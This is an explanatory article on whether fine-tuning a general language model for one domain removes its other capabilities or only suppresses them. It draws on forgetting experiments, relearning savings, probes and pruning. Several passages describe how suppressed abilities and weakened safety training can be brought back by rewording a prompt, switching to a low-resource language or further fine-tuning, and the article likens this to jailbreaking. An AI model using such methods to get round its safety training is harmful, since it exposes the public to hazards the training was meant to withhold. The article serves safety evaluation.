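# Does fine-tuning a general AI model for one domain remove its other capabilities or only suppress them?

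## What it means for a capability to be removed or suppressed

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained AI model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Companies use it to make a general language model good at one field, such as medicine, tax law or customer support, and sell the result as a specialised product. Such a product often does its own task better than the general model and other tasks worse. The lost abilities may have been removed from the model, or they may only be suppressed, so that a differently worded question or a little more training could bring them back. The difference matters a good deal for hazardous abilities, such as helping someone make a poison.

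Suppose an insurer fine-tunes a general model on dental claims. Every training example pairs a dentist's note with the billing code for the treatment. Before fine-tuning, the model would answer "hydrogen" when asked which gas zinc and hydrochloric acid produce. Afterwards, it answers the same question with the billing code for a porcelain crown.

At least three states of the model would produce that reply. Its knowledge of chemistry may be gone, leaving it unable to give a better answer than a billing code. The knowledge may be intact but unused, because fine-tuning has made a billing code the most likely reply to any prompt. Or it may be partly lost, so that a tester who got the model to stop replying with codes would find that it could still do easy chemistry but not harder chemistry. Before running their experiments, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) listed similar possibilities in *Mechanistically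 Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*: fine-tuning against an unwanted ability could delete it, add a thin transformation over it, or strengthen another ability that the model then uses instead. Only deletion removes the ability, and it may not be possible to distinguish deletion from the other two by the output alone.

### From general model to dental product

A language model consists largely of weights, billions of numbers that together turn a stretch of text into a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, the developer starts with random weights and runs an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, through the model. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. The model picks up chemistry this way because the regularities of acids and metals help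 it predict text about them. Its knowledge of zinc, French verbs and billing codes draws on shared weights. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) stresses that nobody can cleanly locate and delete one piece of information in a model's weights the way one could in a database.

The developer then gives the model safety training, using examples of how to handle harmful requests and often people's ratings of its replies, until it declines to explain, for example, how to make a toxic gas in a kitchen.

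Domain fine-tuning repeats the pretraining procedure on data from one field or task, such as dental claims, to make a general model good at it. Jain and colleagues put the usual learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the model's weights, at a tenth to a thousandth of the pretraining rate. Training on the claims neither penalises knowledge of chemistry nor rewards keeping it, so any effect on that knowledge is a side effect of changing the weights to fit the claims.

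How the weights can move depends on the method. Full fine-tuning lets all of them change. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices instead:

*W*′ = *W* + (α/*r*) · *A* · *B*

Here *W* is one of the model's original weight matrices, with *d* rows and *k* columns. *A* has *d* rows and only *r* columns, *B* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and α is a number the developer picks to set the strength of the addition. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which holds about 16.8 million weights. With *r* set to 16, *A* and *B* together hold about 131,000 weights, under 1% of that. *B* starts at zero, so before the first training step the model being fine-tuned is identical to the general model. *W* never changes, so anyone who has *W* and the added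 matrices separately can leave out the addition and recover the general model, including its ability in chemistry.

Biderman and colleagues also measured how much each method weakened other abilities. They trained Llama-2-7B, a 2023 Meta model that is small by today's standards, on programming and on mathematics, and tracked its average score on three tests of common sense and school science. Training on programming questions and answers left the fully fine-tuned version at 0.414 and a LoRA version with *r* = 64 at 0.509. In mathematics, the difference almost vanished at *r* = 256 (0.559 against 0.567). Longer training tended to cause more forgetting, but the type of data also mattered. Under full fine-tuning, repeated passes over some 110,000 programming questions and answers lowered the score more than 20 billion tokens of plain code, which left the model at 0.545.

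LoRA can make a model forget more than full fine-tuning does. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports this for some choices of α and learning rate, at nearly the same accuracy on the new task. There is also some evidence that LoRA's changes concentrate on local features of the text, such as how a sentence opens, according to the survey *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026). Such a change would be enough to explain the porcelain crown example, because a reply that opens with a billing code never gets to the chemistry.

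All the forgetting scores above measure how a model does on a test in its ordinary state. A drop in score is equally consistent with a model that has lost its knowledge of school science and one that still has that knowledge but no longer uses it.

### Catastrophic forgetting and faster relearning

Psychologists met this ambiguity decades earlier, in networks with about a hundred units. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on the 17 sums that involve a one (1 + 1 up to 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 up to 1 + 9) until it made no mistakes, and then trained it on the sums that involve a two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that correct answers on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero after 15. People forget more gradually. McCloskey and Cohen called the network's sudden loss catastrophic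 interference, now better known as catastrophic forgetting. They attributed it to the way such networks use one set of weights for everything they learn, which is also what allows them to generalise.

Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, doubted that the network had forgotten the ones as completely as it seemed to. They rebuilt the network, trained it on the ones and then on the twos, and saw the same collapse. They then adapted a method from Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in 1885 had measured memory by the time a person saves when learning a list for the second time. They trained the network on a mixture of the ones and a set of new sums, the threes. If the ones were gone, the network should learn both sets at the same rate.

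Over the first 25 rounds of retraining, the network made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes, which it had never seen before. When Hetherington and Seidenberg trained a fresh network on both sets from the start, it learned them equally easily, so the advantage had to come from the earlier learning. That advantage emerged only over the longer run. Accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three rounds and to 97.5% in five, but over those five rounds the network did about as well on the threes. Quick recovery alone may therefore be nothing more than quick learning, and telling them apart requires a comparison with new material.

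In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) described a related effect in networks that had lost a set of associations through later training. Retraining the networks on part of the old set also improved their performance on the rest. The dental model could be tested in a similar way, by retraining it on a handful of chemistry answers and checking whether it recovers the others.

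Forgotten material cannot always be relearned quickly. French notes that later work found cases of forgetting that were not "shallow" in this way. Rats that had learned to expect food after 40 seconds, and then after 8 seconds, took as long to return to 40 as they had taken to learn a new interval in the first place, so nothing seemed to remain of the original learning. By contrast, in *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019), a network trained on a growing series of tasks needed less retraining on an old task each time it returned to it.

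### Removal as a cost

The old relearning experiments suggest a way to define the terms. A capability is a task that a model can do under some input, or after slight adjustment, whether or not it does the task by default. So the dental model may have the capability to answer chemistry questions even though it answers every one with a code. A capability is suppressed when the model no longer shows it in ordinary use but recovering it takes far less effort than teaching it from scratch. It is removed when recovering it takes about as much effort as teaching it to a control model, which never had the capability but is otherwise comparable.

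Ebbinghaus's measure turns this into a number. Murre and Chessa (2023), in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, write it as the learning time saved the second time round, divided by the learning time the first time round. Nobody can time how long a language model took to learn chemistry, since the learning was spread through the whole of pretraining, so the control model has to supply the first figure:

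savings = (cost for the control model − cost for the fine-tuned model) / cost for the control model

Suppose the control model needs 1,000 practice questions before it answers 80% of new chemistry questions correctly. If the dental model reaches 80% after 20 practice questions, savings are 0.98 and the chemistry was suppressed. If it needs 950, savings are 0.05 and the insurer can fairly call the chemistry removed. If it needs 500, savings are 0.5 and half the chemistry is lost, so neither "suppressed" nor "removed" is accurate.

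Real measurements do fall between the two ends of the scale above. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, taught a language model with 1.5 billion weights some invented facts, trained it on about 3,000 other new facts until the first ones had partly faded, and then taught it the first ones again. Some comparison versions of the model had seen the same names and possible answers but never paired together, and others had learned a wrong answer. Only the versions that had learned the right pairing relearned it faster, so the savings came from the fact itself and not from familiarity with the words. Relearning took about 18% fewer training steps than learning facts the model had never seen. That is 0.18 on the scale, closer to removed than to suppressed, though the model had learned these facts through fine-tuning, not throughout pretraining. The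 18% is also a secondary figure in Zhou's analysis and comes from one small model.

Zhou tried to make the model forget the facts completely by overwriting them with wrong answers at a higher learning rate. The model then did no better on the old facts than on ones it had never learned, but only because it had stopped functioning as a language model. Such a general breakdown is a poor example of removal, because an insurer's model would lose the dental codes too.

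There are several reasons to treat removal as a matter of degree. The effort needed to recover a capability varies continuously, and the line between "far less" and "about as much" is a judgement. A model might also lose only part of its chemistry, keeping the names of the elements but losing the ability to balance an equation. Jain and colleagues similarly point out that a capability always belongs to some set of inputs, using the example of an electronic adder that works only on 8-bit numbers. A capability's state can also change with further training. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, found that fine-tuning suppressed a behaviour quickly, while the internal features behind it began to erode only much later. A capability could therefore move from suppressed towards removed as a product's maker kept training it.

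Murre and Chessa report an old objection that savings values can be compared directly only when learning proceeds at a steady rate. Otherwise, savings of 0.6 may not mean that twice as much survives as savings of 0.3. Scores also become unreliable when the target is a single perfect performance, which is a reason to set the target at something like 80%.

Bogen and colleagues define removal differently. To them, removing data from a model usually means training a new model from scratch without that data, which specialists call the gold standard of unlearning (training intended to make a model lose specific knowledge while keeping the rest). Their definition concerns where the weights came from, whereas the earlier definition concerns what somebody can get out of them. A model can meet the first and fail the second. For example, a model trained without a particular chemistry paper may still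 be able to infer what the paper contained, because models generalise beyond their training text.

### Three ways to look for a missing capability

The easiest test is to change the prompt. A tester rewords the zinc question, puts a few solved chemistry problems before it, or asks it in another language. If correct answers appear more often than they would by chance, the capability is still there. If none appear, the tester knows only that those prompts failed, and a different one might still work.

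A recovery test goes further by briefly training the model on some examples of the lost task and scoring it on others left out of that training. It uses the effect that Hinton and Plaut analysed. If the model recovers the task far faster than a control model learns it, that is strong evidence of suppression. Without the control, the test proves little, as the ones and threes showed. Slow recovery is evidence of removal only for the kinds and amounts of training that the tester tried.

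The last method examines the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a reply, rather than its answers. A researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, on these activations. If the probe can recover "hydrogen" from them while the model prints a billing code, the information has survived. The model may still be unable to use it, however, and because the probe is itself trained, it may have learned some of what it appears to find in the model. Jain and colleagues nonetheless base their definition of a capability on a simple linear probe. Zhou cites other recent work in which such internal measures predicted how well different models would recover but did not reliably identify which facts would return.

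### Being unable and refusing

A general model asked how to make a toxic gas at home will refuse, but the refusal doesn't show whether it could have answered. Safety training teaches a model to decline requests, including some it could have met in full. A model can also comply and get the chemistry wrong. Testing therefore has to establish both what the model can do and what it will do when asked, and a test that records only "no harmful answer given" doesn't distinguish between them.

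Fine-tuning can change a model's ability without changing its habit of refusing, or the reverse. If dental training left the model's knowledge of chemistry in place but weakened its habit of refusing, the specialised model would be more dangerous than the general one, even if it did worse on every chemistry exam. Jain and colleagues considered this a real possibility. They suggest that safety training may itself be a "wrapper", their term for a thin transformation on top of an intact ability, which a company can accidentally remove by training the model on an unrelated task. Later studies have measured such losses by comparing medical, legal and financial models with the models they were built from.

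Replying to the dangerous question with a billing code is a third outcome, neither a refusal nor an attempt to answer. Scoring it as safe may be a mistake, because if the model is printing codes out of habit, the reply is only as reliable as that habit. A user who gets past it may find that the model still knows the chemistry and doesn't refuse to explain it.

### What the answer means for a claim of safety

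Calling the dental product safe because it answers only dental questions assumes that its other capabilities have been removed. If they are only suppressed, the general model's hazards are out of reach only for people who cannot undo the suppression. A clerk who pastes notes into a form may never manage to undo it, but a customer who can fine-tune the product further, or who has downloaded its weights, could do it with twenty practice questions, given savings of 0.98. In that case, control over who gets access protects the public far more than the product's narrowness does.

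Removal also has limits as a defence. If the control model can learn the hazardous task with little training, reducing the product's ability to the control model's level adds little safety. And if the general model is free to download, anyone who wants its chemistry knowledge can use it instead of the dental version.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, separates methods intended to remove knowledge from those intended only to suppress it, and describes full and irreversible erasure as hard to guarantee. Bogen and colleagues add that a developer can leave a specific document out of the training data but cannot target something as general as how to synthesise a toxic molecule, which a model may piece together from many harmless sources. The insurer in the example wanted correct billing codes and was not trying to remove other knowledge. To claim that the model's chemistry knowledge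 is gone, it needs more evidence than the absence of chemistry from the model's answers.

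## Small models whose skills were known in advance

The insurer cannot say exactly what chemistry its model knew before the dental training, because nobody has a complete list of what a general model can do or of the text it learned from. Any judgement about what fine-tuning destroyed therefore depends on guessing what the model could do before. Jain and colleagues avoided this guess by using models small and artificial enough that the researchers knew their skills in advance. They fine-tuned each model until a skill faded from its answers, then looked inside the model for what remained of the skill and tried to train it back.

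The researchers concluded that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and mostly adds a small change on top of them. Their experiments support this well for fine-tuning at lower learning rates. At higher rates the evidence is less consistent, and in a few cases the old skill did not come back.

### Skills from a program and skills from a grammar

All the models were transformers, the design used in today's large language models. A transformer passes text through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention step, which moves information between positions in the text, and a second step that does further calculation on the result.

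Jain and colleagues made some of their models without any training. They wrote a short program, such as one that counts how often the letter *a* occurs in a string, and used a software library called Tracr to compile it into the weights of a three-block transformer. They therefore knew exactly what each of these models could do and which parts of it were responsible. But nobody builds commercial models this way, and a skill that a programmer put into the weights may respond to fine-tuning differently from one learned from data.

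Jain and colleagues therefore also trained transformers of about three million weights on an artificial grammar, a set of rules that expands symbols at random until only the letters *a*, *b* and *c* remain. Each training example began with tokens naming a task and a letter, followed by a string of 250 letters and the right answer. One task was to count the letter's occurrences in the last 40 positions, and another was to find its sixth occurrence. Because they generated the data themselves, they could control how much training a model got on each task. For some models, 99.9% of the counting examples used *a* and 0.1% used *b*. For others, the split was 50% *a*, 30% *b* and 20% *c*.

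### When a model has a capability

Their definition of a capability does not require the model to give the right answer. They split each input *x* into an identifier, which names the task, and the data *d* to which the task applies. A capability is a function *f* that takes the data to the correct answer. A model *M* with *L* blocks possesses it if, for every input with that task's identifier, there is some block *l* at which

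Read*ₗ*(*M*(*x*)) = *f*(*d*), with *l* ≤ *L*

Read*ₗ* is a linear readout, a weighted sum of the activations at block *l*. Under this definition, a model whose third block computes the number of *a*s still has the capability to count them, even if it then prints something else. Jain and colleagues call the definition idealised and do not expect every skill of a real model to meet it.

They also describe how an old capability relates to a new task. In their account, fine-tuning tends to add a step *g* after an existing function *f*, so that the model computes *g*(*f*(*d*)) for an input *d*. The old capability is strongly relevant if this gives the right answer on every input the task could produce, and weakly relevant if it does so only on the examples in the fine-tuning set. In their example, a model has to continue a film review in the same spirit after an opening that calls the film "definitely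 not bad". Recognising the sentiment of the passage is strongly relevant. Spotting negative words is only weakly relevant, because a model that relies on "not" and "bad" will continue with a complaint.

### Counting one letter by counting another

In the main experiment, Jain and colleagues deliberately gave a model a skill that was weakly relevant to its fine-tuning task. The model could count *a*s, and they fine-tuned it to count *b*s on strings that always had one more *b* than *a*.

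The string *b a c b a b c* has two *a*s and three *b*s, so the correct answer is three. A model can get that answer by counting the *b*s, or by counting the *a*s, which it can already do, and adding one. Both methods are right on every string in the fine-tuning set, so nothing in that set favors counting the *b*s. On a string such as *b c b b a b b*, which has one *a* and five *b*s, counting the *a*s and adding one gives two instead of five.

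The models learned the shortcut. Before fine-tuning, a model that had barely practised on *b* counted *a*s with 100% accuracy and *b*s with 27.1%. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned it for 10,000 iterations (each an adjustment of the weights on one batch of examples) at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the lowest of the three they tried. It then counted *b*s correctly on 99.9% of strings with the fixed difference. On strings without it, the model never counted *b*s correctly, and its accuracy at counting *a*s had dropped to 2.3%. A model that added one to its count of *a*s, whichever letter the prompt named, would get about these scores.

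The shortcut had less effect when it failed on some of the fine-tuning strings. With the fixed difference in only half of them and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the model learned to count *b*s properly, scoring 98.1% on strings without the difference, but its accuracy on the old task of counting *a*s still fell to 11.6%. More practice on *b* during pretraining preserved most of the old skill. A model pretrained on the 50/30/20 split scored 100% on *b* and 87.4% on *a* after fine-tuning at the same rate on data where 80% of strings had the fixed difference. When every string had the difference, though, even this model shifted towards the shortcut. Its accuracy at counting *b*s, almost perfect before fine-tuning, fell to 19.6% on strings where adding one gave the wrong answer.

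The shortcut works only if some part of the first model still counts *a*s, even though its answers alone suggest that it had lost this ability.

### Looking for the wrapper

Jain and colleagues call the added step *g* a wrapper only when they can trace it to a small, specific part of the model. Removing the wrapper should restore the old skill. They looked for wrappers with several methods because each has known weaknesses on its own.

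The most direct method was pruning, which means setting chosen weights to zero. The researchers estimated how much removing each neuron (here, one row of a weight matrix) would reduce the model's errors at counting *a*s, then deleted the neurons with the highest estimates. In models fine-tuned at the lowest rate, deleting five to 15 neurons restored the counting of *a*s, while accuracy on *b*s fell. In the compiled model, deleting a single weight raised accuracy on *a*s by over 60%, but only after fine-tuning on data with the fixed difference of one, as expected if the weight was adding that difference. The pruned model still gave a range of answers, so the improvement did not come from repeating one answer that was often correct.

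Choosing which neurons to prune requires the correct answers to the old task, so in that sense pruning is a very small amount of training. But pruning can only delete, and it is hard to see how deleting a dozen neurons could create an ability to count *a*s that wasn't already there.

Linear probes gave similar results. Jain and colleagues trained one on the output of each block to predict the number of *a*s. In most of the fine-tuned models, the probes did about as well at each block as they had before fine-tuning. The exception was a model with little prior training on *b*, fine-tuned at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, where probe accuracy dropped. Under their definition, a model no longer has a capability if no linear readout can recover it, so this drop counts against the claim that fine-tuning leaves capabilities intact.

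The compiled model's attention step has a known purpose, which allowed a further check. Before fine-tuning, every position attended only to the *a*s. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, the model still attended to the *a*s, even though its task was now to count *b*s. A higher learning rate shifted attention to the *b*s only when the training strings lacked the fixed difference.

A variation on the grammar experiment tests what happens when a user rewords a request. Jain and colleagues gave the counting task three names during pretraining. The model learned to count *a*, *b* and *c* under the first name but only *a*s under the other two. They then fine-tuned it to count *b*s under the first name. It now failed to count *a*s under that name but counted them perfectly under the other two, provided that it had practised enough on *b* in pretraining. Probes also found the number of *a*s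 in the middle blocks when the prompt used the first name. Jain and colleagues compare switching names to jailbreaking, in which a user finds a wording that gets round a model's safety training. The dental model could behave the same way if its fine-tuning data covered only some of the ways people ask questions.

### Training the old skill back

Jain and colleagues call their recovery test reverse fine-tuning. They used a lower learning rate than in the original fine-tuning, because a skill that returns after very small changes to the weights was probably never lost.

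The control was a model that had learned to count *b*s in pretraining and then had to learn to count *a*s. This is a demanding comparison because the control already knew how to count and only had to apply the skill to another letter. It needed about 4,500 iterations to reach perfect accuracy, and did so only at the higher of the two learning rates tested.

Models with plenty of earlier practice on *b* began to count *a*s well again after 100 to 1,000 iterations. With the control's 4,500 iterations as the baseline for learning from scratch, the savings formula gives these models between 0.78 and 0.98. Models with little practice on *b*, which were the most prone to the shortcut, needed about 3,000 iterations. Jain and colleagues describe this as slightly slower, but the savings are only 0.33, which is closer to the removed end of the scale than the suppressed end.

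That 0.33 probably understates what survived, because the control had a head start in counting and never reached perfect accuracy at the lower rate. Both figures also come from curves in a graph, and the point at which a model reaches perfect accuracy is an unreliable measure. Still, retraining took 3,000 iterations to recover a skill that deleting 15 neurons also recovered in the same kind of model. How hard a capability is to recover therefore depends on the method, and someone who can inspect and edit the weights may easily restore one that looks half gone under ordinary retraining.

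Jain and colleagues also tried to remove a skill deliberately, rather than as a side effect. They trained models to report the number of *b*s whenever a prompt asked for the number of *a*s. This mostly taught the models not to give the right answer. Reverse fine-tuning restored the skill about as quickly as it had in the earlier models, and faster than a new model could learn it, and probes could usually still find the number of *a*s.

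### Stories without twists

For a task somewhat closer to ordinary writing than counting letters, Jain and colleagues trained models with 91 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by larger models. An instruction before each story lists what it should contain, such as dialogue, a bad ending or a twist. After pretraining, the models could write several coherent paragraphs that followed such instructions.

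The aim of the fine-tuning was to stop them writing twists. Jain and colleagues did this in three ways:

- **Filtering** left all stories with twists out of the fine-tuning data.
- **Mix and match** did the same, and also replaced the instruction to include foreshadowing with an instruction to include a twist, so that the word "twist" came to stand for something else.
- **Randomisation** left out the twists and added the instruction to include one to stories that had none, which taught the model to ignore it.

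They then retrained every model on stories with twists. They also pretrained a control model on data with all such stories removed, and gave it the same training on twists. To identify twists in the models' stories, they used a version of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, fine-tuned to recognise them with 92% accuracy. The table gives the share of stories with a twist after different amounts of retraining.

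| Model | Fine-tuning rate | Before retraining | 30 iterations | 300 iterations | 3,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | lower | 69% | 88% | 75% | 94% |
| Filtering | higher | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Mix and match | lower | 50% | 81% | 62% | 81% |
| Mix and match | higher | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Randomisation | lower | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Randomisation | higher | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
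| Control (never saw twists) | none | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Leaving twists out of the data did little to stop the models writing them. After filtering at the lower rate, a model still wrote a twist in 69% of its stories when asked for one. Similarly, an insurer that only leaves chemistry out of its dental data would probably do little to remove its model's chemistry skills.

Only randomisation brought a model down to the level of the control, which had never seen a twist in pretraining. The control scored 12%, presumably because of classifier mistakes and occasional accidental twists. Randomisation is therefore the fairest test of recovery, since the models start from the same level. After 300 iterations, the two randomised models wrote twists in 81% and 69% of stories, against 44% for the control. By 3,000 iterations the control had caught up, and the randomised model fine-tuned at the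 higher rate was slightly behind it, at 75%.

Small differences in this table mean little. Mix and match at the higher rate goes from 88% to 50% and back up to 75%, which is hard to explain by relearning. Nearly all the percentages match rounded sixteenths, so each may come from as few as 16 stories. If so, the gap between 44% and 31% after 30 iterations is two stories.

The models' loss on stories with twists, a measure of how badly they predict the text, is better evidence than counting twists in a handful of stories. When the fine-tuned models were retrained, their loss fell steeply within 30 to 300 iterations, to a level that the control never reached. This suggests that something from pretraining had survived and was still useful.

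Jain and colleagues also trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a story contained a twist. At the lower learning rate, none of the three methods removed a meaningful amount of this information, compared with the control. The pattern was similar at the higher rate, though the methods removed somewhat more. Probes for other features, such as a moral or a bad ending, showed almost no difference between models, so the small loss was specific to the twist. Jain and colleagues reasonably treat recognising a twist as necessary for writing one, but recognition is easier, and a model could still recognise twists after losing the ability to write them.

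### From counting letters to large models

The TinyStories models are the most realistic in the paper, but Llama-2-7B has more than seventy times as many weights. The difference in size alone doesn't settle whether the result carries over, and the difference in the kind of skill is a more serious problem. Counting *a*s has one right answer and one function that produces it, so an experiment on it cannot show the partial loss that is possible with a subject as broad as chemistry.

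Jain and colleagues also gave the model an unusually easy shortcut by designing the data so that adding one to an old answer would always work. Their clearest evidence for a small, removable wrapper comes from those cases. When they fine-tuned at higher learning rates on strings where the old and new answers didn't differ by a fixed amount, pruning found no such wrapper. Real data may or may not contain a similar shortcut. The dental claims probably do, because "print a billing code whatever the question" fits the form of every example.

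Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the small models for 10,000 iterations after pretraining them for between 10,000 and 200,000, so fine-tuning lasted at least a twentieth as long as pretraining. Companies normally fine-tune for a far smaller fraction of the original training, so in this respect the experiment was a harsher test than commercial fine-tuning. If a skill can survive it, that is some reason to expect skills to survive proportionally less fine-tuning.

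Less direct evidence from larger models also fits the wrapper account. *TuCo* (2025), a paper on measuring the effect of fine-tuning in models with billions of weights, describes earlier work in which fine-tuning weakened the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, and translating the prompt into a language with little training text brought that ability back. The translated prompts also made harmful replies more likely. This probably happened because the fine-tuning data contained almost nothing in those languages, much as the fine-tuning in the grammar experiment did not cover the renamed counting tasks.

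There is also evidence that small changes can be enough in large models. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that setting fewer than 0.05% of a large model's weights to zero, and changing nothing else, matched full fine-tuning in three common kinds of training. But 0.05% of seven billion weights is still 3.5 million, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't necessarily make the smallest change that would work. When Lu and colleagues trained models by rewarding correct answers, deletion barely affected accuracy on earlier tasks, while full fine-tuning, LoRA and a third method lost up to 5.4 points. Their result also slightly weakens the evidence from the pruning experiments. If deleting weights can by itself produce what looks like new learning, a skill that appears after pruning may not have been complete beforehand, although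 pruning 15 neurons offers much less scope for this than deleting millions of weights.

The learning rate limits the conclusion more than any of these differences. Jain and colleagues restrict the term "fine-tuning" to training at rates well below those of pretraining, so the finding that fine-tuning changes little is partly true by definition. Even within that range, the higher rate damaged the probe results more, for both counting and twists. Above it, some skills failed to return. Retraining the compiled counter at a very low rate restored its old skill after fine-tuning at a rate of 0.01, but retraining at 0.001 did not restore it after fine-tuning at 0.1. Stronger retraining might have worked, but Jain and colleagues themselves attribute the failure to damage from the high rate.

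The learning rate at which fine-tuning disrupts a skill also varies between models. Another compiled model sorted the letters of a string and reported the fifth largest. Fine-tuning it to report a letter of a different rank disrupted the sorting at a learning rate of 0.001, although the counting model still attended to its *a*s after fine-tuning at that rate. The sorting survived only at 0.0001. Compiled skills may be especially fragile because they depend on a few exact weights, with no redundancy. The models trained on the grammar recovered their counting even after fine-tuning at the highest rate used on them, but their rates are not directly comparable because they were used with a different training algorithm.

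For the insurer, this means that what happens to the model's chemistry skills depends on settings that few buyers of a specialised model ever see. It may also depend on how long the fine-tuning lasted. Jain and colleagues stopped at 10,000 iterations, so a skill that looks permanent in their experiments may only have been slow to erode. Luo and colleagues later found such erosion in small models after far longer training.

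## How quickly behaviour changes and how slowly knowledge is erased

Luo and colleagues fine-tuned their models for longer than Jain and colleagues had. They pretrained small transformers for a million steps and then fine-tuned them for up to ten million, long enough for a skill to disappear from the models' output and, much later, from their internal activations. The learning rate affected the speed of these two changes differently. A specialised model probably stops showing some skills long before it loses them, but this is hard to confirm because most studies of larger models look only at output. The delay can also be short. In one of the experiments, a model had almost lost a language after fine-tuning that lasted 1% as long as its pretraining.

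### A grammar with half its rules deleted

The models learned an artificial grammar arranged in layers. Each string starts as one hidden symbol, which a rule expands into an ordered pair of symbols. Each of those expands into another pair, and after four rounds the string has 16 visible tokens. Each level has 24 possible symbols, and each symbol has six alternative expansions, which work like synonyms. No two symbols share an expansion, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from the tokens to the hidden symbols.

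These rules allow about 11 trillion strings. The model saw 128 million of them in pretraining, so it had to learn the rules rather than memorise strings.

For fine-tuning, Luo and colleagues deleted three of each symbol's six rules and trained the model only on strings made with the other three. About one in 33,000 of the original strings uses only those remaining rules. The fine-tuning data taught the model nothing new, and the training included no explicit penalty for using a deleted rule. The deleted rules were just absent from the data, as chemistry would be from a file of dental claims.

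To measure behaviour, the researchers had the model write thousands of strings and counted how often it expanded a hidden symbol with a deleted rule. Before fine-tuning, it did so half the time.

To measure what remained inside the model, they took a string made with the kept rules, swapped one expansion for a deleted synonym, and compared the activations for the two versions:

*q* = (1/*d*) · average of *h*(*x*) · *h*(*Rx*)

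Here *x* is the original string, *Rx* is the string after the swap, and *h* is the list of *d* = 512 activations from which the model predicts the last token, rescaled so that two identical lists give a *q* of 1. A *q* near 1 means the model still treats the deleted rule as a synonym. For comparison, the researchers also swapped in a different symbol altogether, which gave a much lower *q*.

A third test checked whether the model could still interpret text produced by the deleted rules. These rules were used only in the earlier part of the string, and the last token followed the kept rules. To predict that token, the model had to infer the hidden symbols from expansions it no longer wrote, much as someone who has stopped speaking French might still follow a French conversation and reply in English.

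### Output changes first

The share of deleted rules in the output fell from one half to near zero early in fine-tuning, but the similarity *q* stayed close to 1 and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more steps. Until then, the model still predicted almost perfectly from contexts that contained deleted rules. It was still using those rules to interpret what it read, though anyone who looked only at its output would have concluded that it had lost half the grammar. Grammars with eight and ten rules per symbol gave the same pattern.

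The rules closest to the visible tokens disappeared from the output first, and the rule at the top disappeared last. The number of steps this took was roughly

*t* ∝ *k*^(ℓ/2)

where *k* is the number of rules kept per symbol and ℓ is the level, counted from the bottom. With three rules kept, each level takes about 1.7 times as long as the one below it, so the top level takes about five times as long as the bottom. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the strength of the training signal. A rule at the bottom directly determines which token comes next to which, so deleting it makes an obvious difference to the data. A rule at the top influences individual tokens only through several further random choices, and its absence is harder to detect. Their derivation holds strictly only for the bottom level, and they leave open why the formula also fits the levels above.

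The internal representations instead began to decay at about the same time at every level tested, which suggests that the decay and the change in output have different causes.

### Why a lower learning rate delays erasure so much

The researchers attribute this to two kinds of weight change during fine-tuning. While the model still uses deleted rules, successive batches push its weights consistently away from those rules. Once the output fits the new data, that push largely disappears, but each batch is a random sample and still moves the weights slightly in a random direction. These random movements add up and eventually damage whatever the model does not need to fit the new data.

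The training algorithm, Adam, scales its updates so that each weight moves by about the learning rate, η, at every step. If all the moves point the same way, a weight travels a distance of about η*t* in *t* steps. If their directions are random, they mostly cancel out and it travels only about η√*t*, like a person taking each step forwards or backwards at the toss of a coin. The number of steps needed to travel a distance *D* is therefore *D*/η in the first case and (*D*/η)² in the second, which gives

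suppression time ∝ 1/η

erasure time ∝ 1/η²

Suppose that at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, suppression takes a thousand steps and erasure a million. If the rate is cut by a factor of 3.3, to 3 × 10⁻⁵, suppression takes about 3,300 steps and erasure, which slows by the square of that factor, takes about 11 million. Luo and colleagues tested these two rates and 3 × 10⁻⁴. The curves for all three rates lined up when they multiplied the number of training steps by the learning rate for the output and by its square for the representations.

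They also tested the explanation directly by changing the training so that it no longer pushed down tokens that were already very improbable. The use of deleted rules then levelled off at a small value, as expected without that consistent push, but the representations decayed on exactly the same schedule as before. Continued suppression therefore did not cause the decay.

A developer normally trains until the model does the new task well. With a lower learning rate, this takes more steps, but erasure slows by even more, so the model is not as close to erasure when training ends. In the example above, when suppression is complete, the model is 0.1% of the way to erasure at the higher rate and 0.03% at the lower one.

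Two common settings change the time to erasure without affecting suppression. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step, which moves it away from its pretrained value over about 1/(ηλ) steps, where λ is the decay strength. At η = 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1, that is 100,000 steps. If random movements would take longer than this to erase the representations, weight decay makes them disappear sooner. A pull towards the original weights delays erasure. When Luo and colleagues made this pull strong enough, the model stopped writing the deleted rules but kept their representations to the end of the run.

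### Recovering the deleted rules

The researchers then took models from different points in the fine-tuning, retrained them on the full grammar, and counted the steps until deleted rules again made up 45% of expansions. The control was a network with random weights. Models taken from the long interval between suppression and erasure relearned the rules at the upper three levels much faster than the control learned them. After erasure, only the top-level rule still had this advantage. Rules at the other three levels took longer to relearn than the control took to learn them, which would put their scores below zero on the savings scale.

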